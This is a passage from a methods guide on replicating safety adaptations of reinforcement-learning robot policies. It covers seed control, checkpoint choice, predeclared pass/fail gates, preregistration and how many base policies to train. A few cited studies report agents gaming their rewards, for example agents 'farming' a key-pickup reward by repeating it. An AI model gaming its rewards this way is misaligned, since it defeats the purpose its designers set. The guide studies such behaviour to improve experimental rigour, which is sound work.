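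The test needs both halves because identical hashes from one seed show that the seed controls all the randomness in training, and different hashes from different seeds show that the seed affects training. Haridevan and colleagues kept the environment seed and the hardware fixed, so the 7.05% excludes any variation from changing the environment seed.

The robot team can run this test on a few updates before starting the long runs. Because hashes would not reveal a repeated layout or discarded episodes, the team should also count the different floor plans that appear in training and the episodes that reach the learner.

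Different seeds can also generate the same situation. Chen and colleagues trained a model on pictures of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their 65,535 training seeds produced only 21,495 different boards, and 107 of the 128 benchmark puzzles matched a board in the training pool. On a separate set filtered to exclude exact matches, the success rate was 4.7 to 7.9 percentage points lower. The filtering left a larger share of unusual boards, which may explain some of the drop.

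Each stage uses a separate random number generator because evaluation can otherwise interfere with training. In some of the text-based runs that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, the software replaced unreadable answers with random actions. During evaluation, it drew these actions from the training generator, so evaluating a model could change its later training.

### Choosing the checkpoint

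Policies that perform equally well can respond differently to further training. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, demonstrated this with robot policies that first learned by imitating demonstrations. They measured average success and also pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds. If q(c) is the chance of success in a single attempt from starting position c, then

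pass@k = average over c of [1 − (1 − q(c))^k].

Suppose one policy succeeds half the time from every position, while another always succeeds from half the positions and never from the rest. Both have an average success rate of 50%. The first policy's pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, is 99.6%, but the second's is still 50%. The first policy can therefore provide successful examples from every position for later training, rather than from only half of them.

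Sun and colleagues compared the final checkpoint of a run with an earlier one that had similar average success but a higher pass@k for large k. They collected the same number of episodes with each checkpoint, added the successful ones to the original demonstrations, and trained a new policy on each combined dataset. On a threading task, the new policy succeeded in 37.1% of attempts with data from the earlier checkpoint and 32.1% with data from the final one. On a mug-tidying task, the figures were 55.8% and 50.2%.

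These experiments concern task success, not safety, and an earlier checkpoint isn't always better. Among much earlier checkpoints with lower average success, the ranking depended on the task and the amount of further training. The robot team should use the same rule to choose a checkpoint for every base policy. If it took the highest-return checkpoint the first time, it should do so again. If nobody recorded the original rule, the team has to choose one and say so.

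The last checkpoint is the simplest choice, but it may fall during a temporary drop in performance. In another Sokoban experiment, Chen and colleagues trained three models for 1,000 rounds. The final checkpoints solved 74.9% of puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points between models. The checkpoints that did best on validation puzzles solved 78.6% of the test puzzles, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

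The rule for choosing a checkpoint may use only information from before adaptation. If the team adapts several checkpoints and keeps the one with the lowest final cost, it has selected for the result it is trying to test.

### Collecting a buffer with each policy

Reusing the original buffer saves time, but that buffer contains only states that the old policy visited. Suppose a new wheeled robot has a mean cost of 90 per episode and incurs 60% of it in a corridor that the old robot almost never entered. Adaptation from the old buffer might remove all the cost elsewhere but none in the corridor. This would leave a mean cost of 54, more than twice the budget of 25, even if adaptation from the new robot's own data would have worked. The outcome could be better, since changing a neural network's behaviour in some states can also change it in similar states, but the team would be relying on that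 effect without having tested it.

The buffer may lack the new robot's actions even where the states overlap. If the new robot turns left where the old one always turned right, the buffer has no record of the cost of turning left there. Some algorithms for learning from stored data try to limit this problem. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating actions that are missing from the data, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalizes overestimated values, but neither can recover the missing costs.

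*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how badly data from one set of situations can fit another. The researchers added a safety filter to trained policies for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The filter predicts the next state and leaves a margin for error. To set the margin, they measured prediction errors on 500 ordinary transitions and chose a threshold of 0.092, intended to cover 90% of errors. When the car ahead braked, the largest error in an episode was between 0.40 and 0.41.

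A 90% threshold isn't directly comparable to an episode maximum, and the mismatch came from the other car, not from a new policy. Zhou and colleagues traced 97% of the errors above the threshold to periods when the car ahead was changing speed, which their predictor assumed would never happen. They also note that once a margin calibrated on complete episodes changes the filter, it needs fresh calibration or a separate mathematical bound, because the new filter produces different episodes. A new base policy also changes the episodes, so the same caution applies.

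A shared buffer also weakens the test because the outcomes are no longer independent. If the original buffer happened to contain a few unusually useful episodes, every new base policy would benefit from them, and five successes could be partly due to the same luck.

Sharing is legitimate when the shared data is part of the claim. If a company plans to adapt all its future robots from one archive of recorded accidents, a test with that archive would show whether the plan works. Sun and colleagues similarly fine-tuned their earlier and final checkpoints on identical data. The earlier checkpoint again performed better after fine-tuning, so its advantage didn't come only from collecting better data. Researchers may also swap buffers between policies to find out why results disagree.

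### Same recipe or different algorithms

Training the new base policies with several algorithms can make the results hard to interpret, even though it may look like a more demanding test. In one part of the cruise-control study, Zhou and colleagues used three policies, trained with IQL, CQL and behaviour cloning (which imitates recorded driving), all with training seed 0. If the filter had worked on two of them and failed on the third, the cause could have been the third algorithm or bad luck in that one run. Using the same seed number doesn't help, since each algorithm uses its random numbers differently.

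Their main comparison had 12 controllers, including four from IQL, four from CQL and three from behaviour cloning. An episode counted as safe if the car kept its distance at every step and never collided.

| Algorithm | Controllers | Safe episodes without filter | Safe episodes with adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 47.0% | 96.8% |
| IQL | 4 | 42.0% | 95.5% |
| CQL | 4 | 36.3% | 89.6% |

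Several seeds per algorithm let researchers compare differences between algorithms with differences between runs, although these totals combine the seeds. One of the four CQL controllers also learned from poorer data, which may partly explain the lower CQL figure. These methods learn from previously collected data, so the seeds within an algorithm probably share a dataset and therefore aren't fully independent base policies.

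For the wheeled robot, the straightforward design is to train all the new base policies with the original algorithm. To test whether the adaptation also works with another algorithm, the team would need several base policies trained with that algorithm.

### Carrying settings over or tuning again

The team must also decide whether to keep the original adaptation settings. Keeping them tests the recipe as published, while retuning them for each base policy tests whether the method can work with tuning. Success after retuning supports a weaker claim, though perhaps a more realistic one if every user would tune anyway. A team that retunes should give each policy the same number of trials and use separate episodes for tuning and final evaluation.

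The control adaptation or competing method needs to be tuned as carefully as the method being tested. In the cruise-control study, a filter that updates its margin while driving kept 161 of 180 episodes safe, while a filter with a fixed margin, taken directly from the calibration data, kept 144 safe. The updating filter's apparent advantage disappeared when Zhou and colleagues later chose the fixed margin by trying eight values on separate development episodes. In that comparison, the fixed margin kept 162 of 180 episodes safe and the updating filter 158, a difference small enough to be chance.

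### Base policies used during development

A team can't use the base policy on which it developed its method as a fresh test. While working with the first wheeled robot, the team probably tried several learning rates and training lengths and kept those that lowered the robot's cost. Some of those choices may suit only that robot, so the drop in its cost from 60 to 22 is likely to be larger than the drop on a new robot.

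Chen and colleagues dealt with this openly in their image-based Sokoban experiments. Starting from a model trained with seed 0, they tried four ways of continuing its training and scored each on 256 held-out puzzles. A curriculum that favours puzzles the model solves some of the time scored highest at 92.6%, followed by a combined method at 92.2%. They then applied the curriculum recipe unchanged to models from seeds 1 and 2.

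The three models averaged 91.1% on the benchmark. Because Chen and colleagues had used seed 0 to help choose the recipe, they also report the average for seeds 1 and 2 alone, which was 91.3%. Selection therefore seems to have done little to inflate the three-model average, but checking this required the fresh seeds.

On seed 0, continuing the original training reached 89.8%, and the curriculum added only 0.8 points to that. Chen and colleagues ran this control only on seed 0, so the results from fresh seeds 1 and 2 confirm the level of performance but do not show whether the curriculum improves on ordinary further training. For the same reason, the robot team should run its control adaptation on every new base policy.

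Each Sokoban model started from its own earlier checkpoint, and the researchers verified the checkpoint's hash. Without a published hash, it can be hard to tell which checkpoint produced a score, as happened with KEEP. The developers of Trident, a framework for testing network defenders, retrained KEEP and reported a score of −202.34. They wrote that they used the official recipe, but a KEEP checkpoint in their repository records a larger network than the recipe's and a learning rate ten times lower for the part that chooses actions. Rice and colleagues could not tell whether that checkpoint had produced the score, which they could have checked against a hash published with it.

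For each adapted policy, the team should record the hashes of its base policy and buffer, along with the seeds that produced them. Hashes alone can't prove independence, because two checkpoints from the same training run can have different hashes.

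## Setting gates before the runs

Choosing how to score the new robots after seeing their evaluation results can bias the verdict, just as choosing seeds or settings late can. The team could reasonably use the last checkpoint of each adaptation or an average over several, count steps inside hazard zones or separate entries into them, and stop at five base policies or train a sixth.

A predeclared gate removes that choice. It is a pass-or-fail criterion, including its threshold, that the team writes down before the runs it judges.

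The choice of measure alone can make a weak result look strong. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which researchers tried to predict how often people would re-post a social media message. With the same data and model specification, they could predict whether a post would reach ten re-posts with close to 100% accuracy, since few posts do, but could explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts.

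Definitions cause the same trouble. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked whether robot policies lost the ability to perform tasks during further training. In one run, success on a task fell below the threshold at round 160, recovered at round 180 and was below it again at the last measurement. This run counts as a collapse if the rule uses only the last measurement, but not if it requires two low measurements in a row or averages the last five. The paper reports results under all four of its definitions.

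In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that the danger is greatest where researchers have many defensible choices and can easily make another attempt. Vaccaro tested language models under 2,430 combinations of settings for anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, and found effects ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. Training a new base policy takes a lot of compute, but rescoring stored episodes takes little, so a replication of a safety adaptation is vulnerable at the scoring stage.

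### What a gate has to specify

The robot team could write its safety gate as follows. After the last adaptation update, the team runs the adapted policy for 100 episodes on evaluation seeds 5001 to 5100 and averages the total cost per episode. The policy passes if the average is at most 25. If adaptation diverges, the policy fails. If the computer crashes, the team reruns the same seeds. The team counts a failure towards the study's verdict and does not retune the policy.

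This wording fixes the quantity, the unit of analysis, the threshold and its direction, the treatment of broken runs, and the consequence. If the team omits any of these, it can still choose that item after the runs.

A gate needs a precise description of the quantity it tests, because two measurements with the same name can disagree. One car that Tetteh and Fleming trained had a cost of 24.12 in the last round of training, just inside a budget of 25, but 35.48 in evaluation. Their logged return includes the image bonus in versions with the image reward, so it can't show which cars did the task better.

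The unit of analysis for a claim about new base policies is the base policy, and averaging across policies can hide a failure. The five race cars trained with the image reward were within budget on average over the last ten rounds, but one exceeded it. On three of those five seeds, the mean was 23.7 and only two cars were within budget. A gate on the mean would pass both groups. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), which reports experiments on an AI agent system, accordingly states each effect seed by seed and uses pooled counts only descriptively.

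The treatment of broken runs can reverse a result. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a language model when its answer agrees with the majority of its own answers. The model soon gives the same answer nearly every time, and the researchers tried to prevent this with a bonus for rare answers. At one strong setting of the bonus, one of three runs stopped producing answers in a readable format. The outcome below is the share of maths problems for which at least one of 32 attempts was correct:

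| Training | Runs counted | Problems with a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6 | 56.1% |
| Strong bonus, broken run left out | 2 | 76.2% |
| Strong bonus, broken run included | 3 | 53.6% |

Hwang and Hwang report both figures for the strong bonus. A team that chose between them after the runs could present the bonus as a large improvement or as slightly harmful.

A gate should distinguish a failure of the method from a failure of the equipment. If adaptation diverges, a later user could have the same problem, so the run counts as a failure. A power cut is unrelated to the method, so the team can rerun the same seeds. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) reran diverged configurations at a quarter of the learning rate, in a separate diagnostic group. These reruns can help explain a failure without replacing it in the main count.

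The consequence of failing may differ from gate to gate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, lists gates that a checkpoint must pass before release. If the evaluation has fewer than 500 examples, the team evaluates again. If more than about 5% of outputs have formatting errors, the team blocks the checkpoint. Low entropy, meaning very uniform outputs, leads only to further tests.

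### Proving when the team wrote the gates

A hash can show that a document hasn't changed since the hash was published, but not when the document was written. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) recorded hashes of the prediction files for three rounds of reinforcement-learning experiments. Readers can check the released files against these hashes but, as Metoyer acknowledges, have to take the writing times on trust because no outside service received the files or hashes at the time.

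Registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted date a document and let its owner keep it private until publication. Hofman and colleagues suggest committing the document to the project's code repository as a lighter method. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, committed every threshold this way before reading the data it applied to. But a commit's date comes from the author's computer, and the author can alter it. The robot team should also send the commit's hash to someone outside the team or upload the commit to a server that records when it arrived.

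The team has to set the eligibility gate before base training starts and the other gates before the first adaptation. No gate can make the original result a prediction, because the team already knows it. *Where Reliability Lives* discloses that its researchers knew the original result when they designed one of its replications. It also lists what they fixed in advance: the protocol, the seeds and the checks that each run used the intended system.

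### Does preregistration hamper exploration?

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Medicine and psychology have used it for years. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI publication venues do not require it.

Hofman and colleagues designed a short two-stage form for machine learning. Before training, researchers state the question, the outcome, the data, the measures of success and the methods they will compare. After choosing a model, but before opening the test data, they record the model's final settings and any departures from the first stage. The robot team could complete the first stage before base training and the second between base training and adaptation.

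The researchers tried the form with six doctoral students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one plan. One student had planned to fill in missing answers with the mean, later preferred the most common value, but kept the mean because of the form. Half said they would keep to the plan after a disappointing test result, and the other half described steps that would reuse the test data. All but one saw benefits in the form. A study of six students from one university can't show that preregistration makes results more reliable, but their answers suggest that some researchers need an explanation of why to preregister as well as the form.

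Preregistration applies to the test of a claim, so researchers can still explore before and after the test if they label the results as exploratory. This is the main reply to one student's objection that committing in advance would limit creativity. Another student worried that preregistration would have ruled out an earlier project that produced useful insights about neural networks, then realised that the project had been exploratory and didn't need to be preregistered. Researchers may also change the plan if they report the change.

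The objection is even weaker for a replication, because most of the exploration happened on the first robot. Vaccaro adds that researchers should disclose this history, including how many versions they tried. A record of fifteen learning rates tried on the first robot would help readers judge how much of its result came from selection.

The practical drawbacks are harder to dismiss. *Reproducibility* notes that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have used it still recommend it on balance. Preregistration also can't fix a bad measure. If a robot can meet its cost limit by standing still, a gate on cost alone is a poor test even if the team registers it early.

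### Gates for the wheeled robot

The team sets five gates:

| Gate | Condition for passing | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The base policy has a mean cost of at least 40 | Set the policy aside, report it and use the next seed |
| Safety | The adapted policy has a mean cost of at most 25 | The base policy counts as a failure |
| Task | The adapted policy keeps at least 90% of the base policy's return | The base policy counts as a failure |
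| Attribution | The adaptation cuts mean cost by at least 10 more than the control adaptation does | The base policy counts as a failure |
| Study rule | At least 4 of 5 eligible base policies pass the safety, task and attribution gates | The team does not claim that the result replicated |

A base policy with a mean cost of 24 would pass the safety gate before any adaptation, so it can't show that the adaptation works. The eligibility threshold of 40 is 15 above the budget, which is five times the standard error of a 100-episode mean. A policy whose cost falls from 40 to the budget of 25 can also pass the attribution gate, provided the control adaptation cuts the cost by no more than 5.

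In one of Metoyer's comparisons, which had no such gate, none of the 20 agents in either group learned the task. A secondary measure, based on average success during training, still differed significantly in the predicted direction, although the values were only 0.025 and 0.022. Metoyer later excluded this result as evidence, but an eligibility gate would have excluded the comparison in advance.

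An ineligible policy neither passes nor fails. Li and Sreedhar call such cases "unscoreable". They edited the training text of small language models to destroy a grammatical rule, and in one condition the rule disappeared in all three runs, as predicted. But the edit had also damaged unrelated abilities in two of the runs, so they did not score the prediction.

The team should use separate evaluation episodes to decide whether a policy is eligible and to measure its starting cost. A policy with a true mean cost of 38 can score 41 by luck and qualify. If the team reused that score as the starting cost, the policy would probably appear to improve even without adaptation. The team should also report how many policies it set aside. If it trains twelve to find five eligible ones, its claim doesn't cover policies like the other seven.

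**Safety.** This threshold is the cost budget, which existed before the experiment. A budget of 25 is common in simulated benchmarks, and *SteinGate* (2026) uses limits of 25 and 40. For a real robot, the budget should depend on how much damage contact with a hazard causes. Because the gate applies to an average, a team worried about rare disasters could add a second limit on, for example, the share of episodes with a cost above 100.

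An absolute limit is harder to meet from a worse starting point. That is appropriate for a claim that adapted robots meet the budget, but a claim about proportional reduction would need a different gate.

The 90% threshold for task performance should reflect the loss the robot's owner would accept in exchange for safety, such as reaching nine targets in the time it used to take to reach ten. A percentage threshold works only if a score of zero has a clear meaning. In Tetteh and Fleming's hardest driving setting, cars without the image reward had a mean return of −653. Ninety percent of that is −588, a better score, so a gate meant to allow a small loss would require an improvement. Counting the targets reached avoids this problem.

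**Attribution.** Any further training can change a policy's cost, for example by making the robot steer more smoothly or by damaging the policy so that it moves less. The control adaptation uses the same base policy, buffer, update size and update length, but no useful safety information. The team could, for example, shuffle the recorded costs among the transitions, so that the penalty remains but no longer indicates which actions were unsafe.

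If C stands for mean cost, the extra reduction is

(C_base − C_adapted) − (C_base − C_control) = C_control − C_adapted.

The base cost cancels, so the gate requires the adapted policy's mean cost to be at least 10 lower than the control policy's. With a standard error of 3 for each mean, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2. If the two policies had the same true mean cost, the adapted policy would pass the gate by chance less than 1% of the time.

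The choice of control affects how large the method's benefit appears. In the 4×4 Frozen Lake experiment of *SafeAdapt* (2026), elastic weight consolidation achieved half of SafeAdapt's gain in safety over plain fine-tuning, without a certificate.

**Checking the gates on known policies.** A gate is useful only if some policies can pass it and others can fail it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes gates that fell short in each way during the training of a simulated humanoid. One was meant to hold back harder exercises until the humanoid was ready, but it never blocked an increase in difficulty. All seven increases happened at about the fastest permitted rate, so the gate worked like a timer. Another gate required a foot to be in the air for 50% of its swing, but the reference motion the humanoid was copying reached only about 30% at that setting.

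The robot team can test its gates on policies it already has. The original base policy should fail the safety gate, the original adapted policy should normally pass, and a robot that never moves should pass the safety gate and fail the task gate.

### Thresholds copied from the original result

Requiring new policies to match the original one, with a mean cost of at most 22 and at least 92% of the return, would be too strict. Measurements vary, so a new policy exactly as good as the original would score above 22 about half the time. Even if cost were the only gate, five such policies would satisfy the 4-of-5 rule with probability 0.19. If the return gate had the same problem and the two measurements were independent, the probability would fall below 0.02.

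Copying the original figures would also turn any luck or tuning that favoured the first robot into a requirement for every later one.

With the threshold at 25, a policy whose true mean cost is 22 passes about 84% of the time when the team runs 100 episodes. With 900 episodes, the standard error falls to 1 and the policy passes more than 99% of the time. The gate should therefore specify the number of episodes. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* shows that evaluation noise can be substantial even with 210 episodes. Four evaluations of that size on one unchanged checkpoint gave success rates from 54.8% to 62.9%.

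### How gates combine

If an adapted policy passes each of the safety, task and attribution gates with probability 0.8, and the three outcomes are independent, it passes all three with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. All five base policies do so with probability 0.51⁵ ≈ 0.035. A team that required every policy to pass every gate would therefore almost always reject an adaptation that passes each gate 80% of the time.

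The 4-of-5 rule tolerates one failure. If p is the probability that a base policy passes all three gates, the study succeeds with probability

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Chance that one base policy passes every gate | All five pass | At least four of five pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

For a base policy to have a 0.8 chance of passing all three independent gates, its chance of passing each one has to be about 0.93. Adding gates therefore makes a study stricter, even if each new gate looks easy.

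In practice, the gates are correlated because they all test the same adapted policy. A low cost helps a policy pass both the safety and attribution gates. A robot that barely moves will probably pass the safety gate and fail the task gate. If a policy has a 0.8 probability of passing each gate, its probability of passing all three could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The probability of meeting the 4-of-5 rule would then be between 0.09 and 0.74.

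The result also depends on whether the study rule counts passes for each gate separately or counts only robots that pass all the gates. Suppose that, of five robots, one fails only the safety gate, another only the task gate and a third only the attribution gate. Four robots pass any given gate, but only two pass all three. The team's rule counts only robots that pass all three, so this study fails.

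Replacing a single failed run can make the rule much easier to satisfy. If each base policy has a 0.5 chance of passing, the results satisfy the rule with probability 0.19. If the team also replaces one failed run with a new seed whenever it sees three passes and two failures, because that run looked odd, the probability rises to 0.34. The team therefore has to define in advance what counts as a broken run.

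### A replication with unchanged criteria

Hwang and Hwang applied fixed criteria in a replication of their own work on policy collapse. Their theory gives two boundaries for the strength of exploration, meaning any training term that keeps the policy's answers varied. Below the lower boundary, every policy should collapse onto one answer, and above the upper boundary, even a collapsed policy should recover. Between the boundaries, the result can depend on the starting policy. A run violates a boundary if the policy ends with varied answers when exploration is below the lower one, or ends collapsed when exploration is above the upper one.

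The researchers repeated their experiments with new seeds but the same code, data, starting policies, hyperparameters and criteria. They found no violations in 140 entries from 132 distinct runs. In eight of the runs, the strength of exploration changed gradually, so each of those runs has one entry per boundary.

Several runs were 2.2%, 1.4% and 0.5% from a boundary, close enough to make the test demanding. But at the closest setting, the criterion could have missed a violation. Under the theory, a policy still committed to one answer would give that answer a probability of 0.247, which is below the 0.3 criterion for collapse. Hwang and Hwang point this out and report that the actual probabilities were between 0.138 and 0.150, which shows that the policies had not stayed committed.

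The replication supports the boundaries for new training seeds. It used no new base policies, so it gives the robot team an example of reusing criteria unchanged, but no evidence about how often adaptations survive a change of base policy.

### Repairing a faulty gate

Some faults appear only after the runs have begun. Metoyer trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, with extra rewards for events such as picking up the key. An agent could "farm" these rewards by dropping the key and picking it up again, and Metoyer counted more than five repeats per episode as farming. All ten agents in a control group met this definition, even though they earned the reward only once and had nothing to gain from repeats. They had failed to learn the task and handled the key many times while wandering through long episodes.

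Metoyer left the failed prediction in the results and published a correction. After the same fault affected another group, Metoyer changed the rule for the next round so it applied only where repeats earned a reward. Metoyer also re-scored some early runs under revised categories, which lowered the count of farming agents in one setting from 10 of 10 to 9. The paper gives both counts and labels the new one exploratory.

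Suppose the robot team has results for two of its five base policies when it finds that the simulator counts a step twice wherever two hazard zones overlap. The team should stop before reading any more results and write a dated amendment that describes the fault, the correction and the results it has already seen. It can then recalculate the cost of every base, adapted and control policy from the stored episodes, and report the verdict under both the old and the new count. If those episodes don't contain enough information, it can run the saved policies again. If the wrong costs also entered the buffers, the team has to repeat the adaptations too, because they were trained on those costs.

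Double counting is a fault whether it raises or lowers the result. But if a threshold merely seems too strict after three failures, the team should keep it unless they can show that no policy could have met it.

The team should keep the faulty runs too. *Where Reliability Lives* replaced five runs because it was unclear which model had produced them, and kept the retired runs under labels. Its researchers had earlier destroyed a contaminated dataset without looking at it. This kept the data from influencing them, but nobody else can check whether it was contaminated. Sealing the files and publishing their hash would have prevented that influence and still allowed a later check.

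If the team finds the fault only after seeing all five results, the corrected verdict is exploratory. The team can use the new gate to reach a confirmatory verdict only on base policies whose results they have not yet seen.

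## How many base policies are needed and how to analyse them

The robot team's study rule requires five eligible base policies. The team would get much weaker evidence about robots not yet trained with the recipe if, to save computing time, it instead trained one base policy and adapted it many times, or ran thousands of episodes with each adapted robot.

### Why the base policy is the unit

Suppose the team adapts one base policy 15 times and runs each adapted policy for 100 episodes. The resulting 1,500 episode costs all come from versions of the same network. If that network happened to learn unusually wide turns around hazards, costs are lower in all 1,500 episodes. The team therefore has only one observation to support a claim about base policies.

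A simple model makes this exact. The cost of one episode is the recipe's overall mean plus three random deviations, one for the base policy, one for the adaptation run and one for the episode. Let s_b, s_a and s_e be the standard deviations of these three terms. With B base policies, A adaptation runs on each and E episodes per run, the variance of the average cost is

Var(mean) = s_b²/B + s_a²/(BA) + s_e²/(BAE).

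The formula divides each variance by the number of independent draws of that kind. It divides s_b² only by B, so extra adaptation runs and episodes can't reduce the first term.

Suppose the standard deviations are 4 between base policies, 3 between adaptation runs on the same base policy and 20 between episodes. The team can afford 15 adaptation runs of 100 episodes each, and has to decide how many base policies to spread them over:

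| Base policies | Adaptation runs on each | Variance from base policies | Variance from adaptation | Variance from episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 16.00 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.20 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.4 |

The number of episodes is the same in every row. Raising the standard deviation of single episodes to 30, the value used earlier for the first robot, would only change the standard errors to 4.1, 2.1 and 1.5.

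Treating the 15 adaptation runs of a single base policy as 15 independent robots gives a standard error of √((3² + 20²/100)/15) ≈ 0.9, less than a quarter of the true 4.1. The data would not reveal the mistake, because one base policy is not enough to estimate s_b.

With one adaptation run per base policy, the team can't separate luck in base training from luck in adaptation. The standard error of the mean is still correct, since both kinds of luck contribute to the differences between the robots.

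### The price of a base policy

Fifteen base policies give the smallest standard error in the table, but the team also has to train them. If training a base policy costs c_b and one adaptation run with its evaluation costs c_a, the most efficient number of adaptation runs per base policy is

A = √[(c_b/c_a) × (s_a² + s_e²/E)/s_b²].

With the standard deviations above, this gives 0.9 adaptation runs per base policy when training a base policy takes as much compute as one adaptation run, so the team should adapt each base policy once. When base training takes ten times as much compute, it gives 2.9, which rounds to three. Five base policies with three adaptation runs each then use as much compute as 65 adaptation runs and have a standard error of 2.0. Six base policies with one run each use as much as 66 and have a standard error of 2.2. A single base policy with 55 adaptation runs also uses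 as much as 65, but its standard error is 4.0.

Training time varies widely. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained an ordinary agent for 500 million steps in 13 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, so training 15 base policies this way would take a little over three hours. Their whole evaluation took two weeks, and they estimate that an equivalent one on Safety-Gymnasium, an older benchmark with a slower simulator, would have taken close to a year. In *The MultiBERTs*, training one language model took about 1,728 TPU-hours (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips).

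The expense of training base models is a reason to share them. MultiBERTs published 25 BERT models trained from different random starting parameters and with the training text in different orders, so anyone can test a change to BERT on all 25 without repeating the original training. A published set of independently trained robot policies would help replicators in the same way, although each team would still have to collect its own buffers.

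### Resampling base policies and test cases together

The nested formula helps with planning. To analyse finished runs, the MultiBERTs researchers propose the multi-bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the base models and the test cases. The robot team could use it because all its robots drive the same 100 evaluation episodes:

1. Draw five base policies at random from the five, with replacement. Some appear more than once and others not at all.
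2. Draw 100 evaluation episodes from the 100 in the same way.
3. For each drawn base policy, average the cost over the drawn episodes before and after adaptation, and subtract. If a base policy has several adaptation runs, average over them first.
4. Average these reductions over the drawn base policies and store the result.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times. The spread of the stored values estimates the uncertainty. The share of values below zero is a one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that adaptation doesn't reduce cost.

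Step 3 uses the same draws for the base and adapted versions. This keeps each adapted policy paired with the base policy it was adapted from, so differences that affect both versions cancel.

The researchers demonstrated the method on something close to a safety adaptation, though without reinforcement learning. They measured gender bias in systems that decide which person a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation between a system's gender associations for 60 occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations. To reduce the bias, they trained each of the 25 base models for another 50,000 steps on text in which gendered pronouns were randomly swapped. They then built five of these pronoun systems on each base model and each adapted model.

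The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), while accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.6% to 62.3% (p = 0.210). A non-significant change doesn't prove that performance was preserved, so the robot team still needs its 90% task gate.

The base models differed widely before the intervention. When the researchers averaged the five systems built on each base model, the averages had a spread of 0.11 around a mean of 0.45. To see what spread to expect if the pretraining seed didn't matter, they also averaged random groups of five systems drawn regardless of base model, and those averages had a spread of only 0.05. If these spreads are standard deviations, pretraining accounts for at least about two-thirds of the variance under the nested formula, even allowing for rounding.

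Two of the base models, with 25 systems built on each, had bias scores of 0.368 and 0.571. The gap of 0.203 is larger than the average effect of the intervention. A single comparison between an adapted version of the more biased model and an unadapted version of the less biased one could easily have misled someone into concluding that the intervention failed.

The models also differed more on unusual test cases. On sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut, accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds. Safety tests often use unusual situations too, so an estimate of s_b from ordinary driving may be too low for them.

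Resampling only one source of variation can make a result look stronger than it is. The researchers also trained 25 models from the beginning on the swapped text and compared them with the models that had received only the extra 50,000 steps. The average bias was 0.064 lower with full training:

| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
| Base models only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
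| Base models and occupations | 0.132 |

Shen's interval for language-model agents, which resampled the test problems while holding both policies fixed, corresponds to the middle row.

The mathematical guarantee for the multi-bootstrap holds only for large numbers of base models and test cases. With only five base policies, its interval is usually too narrow, so the team should report an interval designed for small samples as its main result.

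### Seed counts in published experiments

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, credits Henderson and colleagues (2018) and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) with showing how small numbers of runs and variation between seeds distort conclusions in reinforcement learning.

Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms, seven of them designed for safety, with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. They then calculated how wide a 95% interval for the final reward or cost would have been with fewer seeds. Averaged over tasks and algorithms, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Further seeds narrowed it by smaller amounts.

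Much of the early improvement would occur with almost any data. When results follow a bell-shaped distribution and researchers have to estimate its standard deviation from the same runs, the width of a 95% interval depends on the number of runs as follows:

| Base policies | Interval for the mean, in standard deviations | Prediction interval for the next base policy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
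| 2 | ±9.0 | ±15.6 |
| 3 | ±2.5 | ±5.0 |
| 5 | ±1.2 | ±3.0 |
| 10 | ±0.7 | ±2.4 |
| 20 | ±0.5 | ±2.1 |

The interval for the mean describes the recipe's average result, while a prediction interval shows where one more base policy's result is likely to fall. The prediction interval never becomes narrower than about two standard deviations on each side, because collecting more data doesn't reduce the variation between base policies.

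The averages in CRAX hide large differences between tasks. With 10 seeds, the interval was about 5% of the mean on two navigation tasks but about 30% on three others, including one where a six-legged robot has to walk with some feet off the ground. On the hardest tasks, the interval stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds, because an agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. A small sample can give a poor estimate of the standard deviation as well as of the mean. Even with five runs, the true standard deviation could be between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate. A team that trains two or three pilot policies to plan its study should therefore try several values of s_b in the formula.

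These experiments trained agents from scratch and measured their final scores. The reduction in cost from an adaptation may vary less than these scores, since each adapted policy is compared with its own base policy.

#### The 99-seed estimate

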